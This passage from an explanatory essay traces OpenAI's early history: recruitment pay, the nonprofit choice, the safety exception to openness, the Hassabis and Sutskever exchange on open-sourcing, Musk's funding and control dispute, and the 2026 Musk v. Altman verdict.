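Goodfellow's case is the hardest to explain as a choice of mission over money. He had told Brockman that money was not his main concern, though he wanted to be able to buy a house in the Bay Area. Brockman planned to give him the founders' terms, and wondered in the same email whether signing bonuses might help win people over. Ten months of a $275,000 salary comes to about $230,000, so most of the $800,000 probably came from a signing bonus. Google would have paid him about $640,000 over the same ten months. OpenAI therefore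 seems to have paid him more than Google had been paying, although Google may have offered him a raise to stay.

The emails also show that OpenAI's leaders did not expect the mission to be enough for everyone. Andrew Tulloch, an engineer earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut, and Brockman expected him to negotiate. Brockman also thought OpenAI might have lost an internship candidate because Facebook offered the same monthly pay plus free housing. Musk's answer was to offer more money. But money did not keep Goodfellow, who went back to Google after 11 months.

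## Why OpenAI began as a nonprofit

The founders explained their choice of a nonprofit at the start of their December 2015 announcement, which *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the same day. They wrote that OpenAI would develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return," and that having no financial obligations would let it concentrate on doing good. They also wrote that AI should be an extension of "individual human wills" and should spread as widely as safety allowed. Metz's account seems similar, judging by Shortform's summary of *Genius Makers*.

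The founders also expected many AI systems to keep one another in check, an idea that Isaacson traces to Musk and Altman's dinner. Brockman repeated it in his draft replies to Wired's fact-checker in March 2016, though he did not claim to have all the answers. Musk gave the same reason a month later in a reply for the New York Times columnist Maureen Dowd. He wrote that they had created OpenAI so that AI's power would be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person."

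The argument was less settled in YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*, an early draft of the announcement, which Brockman sent to Musk on 22 November 2015. The draft describes a future in which "many independent agents" work with many people and cooperate with one another. But it also compares AGI to the International Space Station, as something humankind should build together and the world should own. A single shared project is closer to what Demis Hassabis wanted than to a balance among rivals.

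### An exception for safety

The founders never planned to publish everything. In his June 2015 plan, Altman expected "an ongoing conversation" about what to open-source. In October he suggested a safety board, with Musk and himself as its first members, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). By 20 November his plan gave this power to the main board instead. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would mention the rule. The published emails do not show whether OpenAI adopted it.

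The YC AI draft has the same reservation. The group would share its work freely, but "at the researchers' discretion and with an exception for safety."

In the draft openings for the announcement that Musk and Altman exchanged on 8 December, both men wrote of spreading AI "as broadly as possible", without the exception for safety. The announcement three days later restored it, with the words "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words the next day.

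The announcement on OpenAI's website now ends that sentence at "as possible", without "safely". The change is unlikely to be a cover-up, because "safely" would help OpenAI answer the charge that it had promised to publish everything. An editor may have tidied an awkward phrase. But anyone who reads only the current page will think the founders promised more openness than they did.

### The argument with Hassabis

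On 2 January 2016, Hassabis emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket and to criticise OpenAI's enthusiasm for open-sourcing. He had seen Musk, Altman and others "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI" in interviews. He warned that open-sourcing would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger, and he asked for Musk's counter-arguments. The copies released in 2024 hide the sender's name, but the trial exhibit shows it, and Internal Tech Emails (2026) prints the message in full.

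As the head of a rival laboratory, Hassabis had an obvious interest in the matter, but the argument he pointed Musk to came from the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015).

Alexander's argument depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is gradual, many groups will have systems of similar strength, and the main worry is who controls them. Alexander thought OpenAI's approach made the most sense in that case. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others feared a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in ability. In Alexander's example, an AI is about as clever as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. Other systems would then be far too weak to keep it in check.

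The essay describes an imaginary race between two researchers to build such a system. Dr. Good wants to spend years making sure that her AI is stable and protects human values. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Skipping the safety work saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins if the two teams are equally capable. The hope is that the best researchers will understand the danger and join Dr. Good, giving her an advantage. Open-sourcing removes that advantage, because Dr. Amoral can use the discoveries Dr. Good's team publishes without doing the safety work.

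Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever, Altman and Brockman within minutes, and Sutskever replied in less than an hour. He accurately summarised the essay as arguing that if a hard takeoff happens, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He did not dispute this, and answered that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

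Sutskever's plan works only if OpenAI can tell when it is getting close. A hard takeoff is dangerous partly because there may be little warning, and nobody can take back published research. His reply therefore suits gradual progress much better than the hard takeoff Hassabis had raised. The exhibit contains no answer to Hassabis himself.

Recruitment is the only reason Sutskever gave for sharing research, though he may have had others that he left out of a short email to colleagues. Eleven weeks later, Brockman's answer for the fact-checker described almost the same policy but did not mention recruitment. He wrote that giving research away was best for the world in the short term, and that it might later be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He also made the exception sound narrower than Sutskever had, because delaying the release of one dangerous technology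 is a smaller step than ceasing to share the science.

In private, Brockman was ready to defend secrecy. In May 2016 he told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to talk to him, apparently because they feared that OpenAI would persuade the public that closed AI was wrong. According to The Verge, he planned to reply, "We don't have a problem with people keeping things proprietary". He added that OpenAI might earn revenue itself one day.

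### What Musk agreed to

In his 2024 lawsuit, Musk alleged that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, as Fortune reported. OpenAI (2024) responded by publishing Sutskever's email and Musk's one-word reply, "Yup," as evidence that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI." In the main text of its post, OpenAI ended its quotation from the email just before the words about recruitment.

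OpenAI was right that Musk knew openness would not last. His quick "Yup" was not a formal agreement, but he had read the argument and forwarded it, and he did not object to Sutskever's answer. However, they were discussing secrecy for the sake of safety, while Musk's later complaint was mainly about Microsoft. When Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3 in September 2020, he wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open." Altman told him the following month that OpenAI needed many billions of dollars to keep up with DeepMind, and that it could still offer everyone access to the model.

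That is a commercial reason, and OpenAI had once ruled out commercial secrecy. In an undated copy of its mission page, OpenAI wrote, "We will not keep information private for private benefit", and added that it expected formal processes to one day keep some technologies private for safety. Musk's "Yup" is therefore a defense against the charge that OpenAI stopped publishing dangerous research, but not against the charge that it closed its work to please an investor.

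### The $1 billion

The YC AI draft named nine donors who had committed more than $100 million in total: Musk, Altman, Brockman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel, the YC partner Jessica Livingston, Amazon, the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC. The published announcement gave a total of $1 billion. According to TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy*, the donors were the same except that YC's research arm replaced YC. Musk had asked for the larger number and promised to cover any shortfall, so most of the extra $900 million was probably his promise rather than new money from others.

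The announcement added that OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the total in the next few years. Two months later, the actual budget was close to the figure Musk had called too small. The Verge summarises emails from February 2016 in which Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years. Altman would contribute $10 million a year and other donors $5 million. If all the gifts lasted three years, they would total $105 million.

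Musk took his commitment seriously at first. In July 2016, when he thought that none of his money had reached OpenAI, he told his adviser Jared Birchall, "My credibility is at stake here." Birchall's records show gifts of $15.4 million in 2016 and $16 million in 2017. OpenAI's tax returns for those years list combined revenue of about $46 million, so Musk provided roughly two-thirds of the money, though the exact share is uncertain because some of his gifts passed through another nonprofit. Brockman's notes from November 2017 give a similar figure. They record Musk complaining that he had not expected to be "70% of the cash contributions" and that the other people named on the website "haven't contributed."

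By then Musk had stopped his regular donations. Birchall held back the quarterly $5 million in August 2017, during the argument over control, and Musk told him to continue. Altman testified that this left the organisation running "on a shoestring", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but got slightly less than half.

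OpenAI says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. Tax filings support this, since TechStory reports that they show $133.2 million in donations through 2021, about 13% of the $1 billion. Reports of the trial, such as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), put Musk's contribution at $38 million. He had claimed about $100 million in a March 2023 post.

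The $1 billion figure helped OpenAI's image more than its budget. Musk did not cover the gap, but he had never set a date for doing so, and his colleagues had not planned to spend that much soon.

### Who wanted a nonprofit

In his first email to Musk, in May 2015, Altman suggested that the technology could belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit", while the people building it received "startup-like compensation". In June he proposed giving researchers stock in YC, so that they could become rich without a financial interest in what they built. Altman thought this would remove some of the conflict between profit and safety.

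When Altman told Musk on 20 November that YC AI would be a Delaware nonprofit, Musk objected that getting stock from one organisation and a salary from another confused people's incentives. He thought it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary for-profit company with a charity beside it. OpenAI opened its December 2024 case against him with this email, under the heading that he had questioned the nonprofit from the start.

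Musk seems to have changed his mind within days. In another email from that November, which The Verge summarises, he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", the American tax term for a charity. It could eventually run a surplus, which would go into its reserves. The summary does not give the day, but this was probably the later message, because Musk mentioned a "great call" with Brockman, and Brockman's email of 22 November thanks him for a call. OpenAI's heading is accurate about 20 November but misleading about the whole month. The lab's articles of incorporation, filed on 8 December, described it as "not organized for the private gain of any person."

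Musk had doubts again in December 2016. He told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move."

### The talks of 2017

By the summer of 2017, Sutskever and Brockman had concluded that they needed far more computing power than donations could buy. In a July email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever asked to expand from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks. He thought spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially, and that AGI might eventually need almost $10 billion in hardware. OpenAI's revenue for the whole of 2017 was about $33 million.

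This also weakened the original case for openness, because few of those who could copy published code could afford the machines to make full use of it. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, made this point to Musk in January 2018. He wrote that if OpenAI could not compete with Google but kept publishing, it might be "making things worse" by giving Google advances it could quickly use at a much larger scale.

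Musk and his colleagues agreed that summer to create a for-profit company but could not agree on who would run it. He wanted to be chief executive, with more than half of the shares and the right to appoint four directors. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but expected this to change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people. On 15 September 2017, Birchall registered a public benefit corporation for this purpose, which OpenAI says he did on Musk's instructions. Five days later, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to warn Musk that he could end up with an "AGI dictatorship" of his own. He replied nine minutes later that they could leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would not fund it again until they had committed to stay.

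Musk's lawyers interpret these events differently in the court filing quoted in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). They wrote that Musk had considered several structures but insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". They claimed that his co-founders secretly planned a for-profit company while Musk was still supporting the charity. As evidence, they cited Brockman's private notes from November 2017, where he wrote that he and Sutskever could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie."

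OpenAI replied with longer extracts. According to notes of a September call, Musk had asked how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and also a company, and wanted the nonprofit to survive only "in some form". OpenAI also said that Brockman and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms because they did not want to make a promise they might break, and that Musk and his staff knew what the two men preferred.

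The longer September notes support OpenAI because they show that Musk was willing to move the main work into a company. The November notes are harder for OpenAI to explain. Brockman expected Musk to say that they had not been honest with him about "still wanting to do the for profit just without him", and he thought Musk would be correct. Musk's filing omits the words "just without him". Although Brockman's admission is still awkward with those words included, they make the quarrel look less like a defence of charity and more like a fight over who would own the company.

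### The verdict

In Musk v. Altman, Musk accused the defendants of breaching a charitable trust and of enriching themselves unjustly. He sought Altman's removal from the board, an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, and hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day and said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it. The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI had to show that any harm occurred before August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had known about the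 restructuring plans as early as 2021. He did not sue until 2024. His public complaint in September 2020 that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI probably did not help his case.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) points out that the verdict form dealt only with the time limits. The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had made Musk a binding promise in 2015 or broken one later. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His chances may be poor. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said that findings about time limits can very rarely be appealed because the rule is usually clear.
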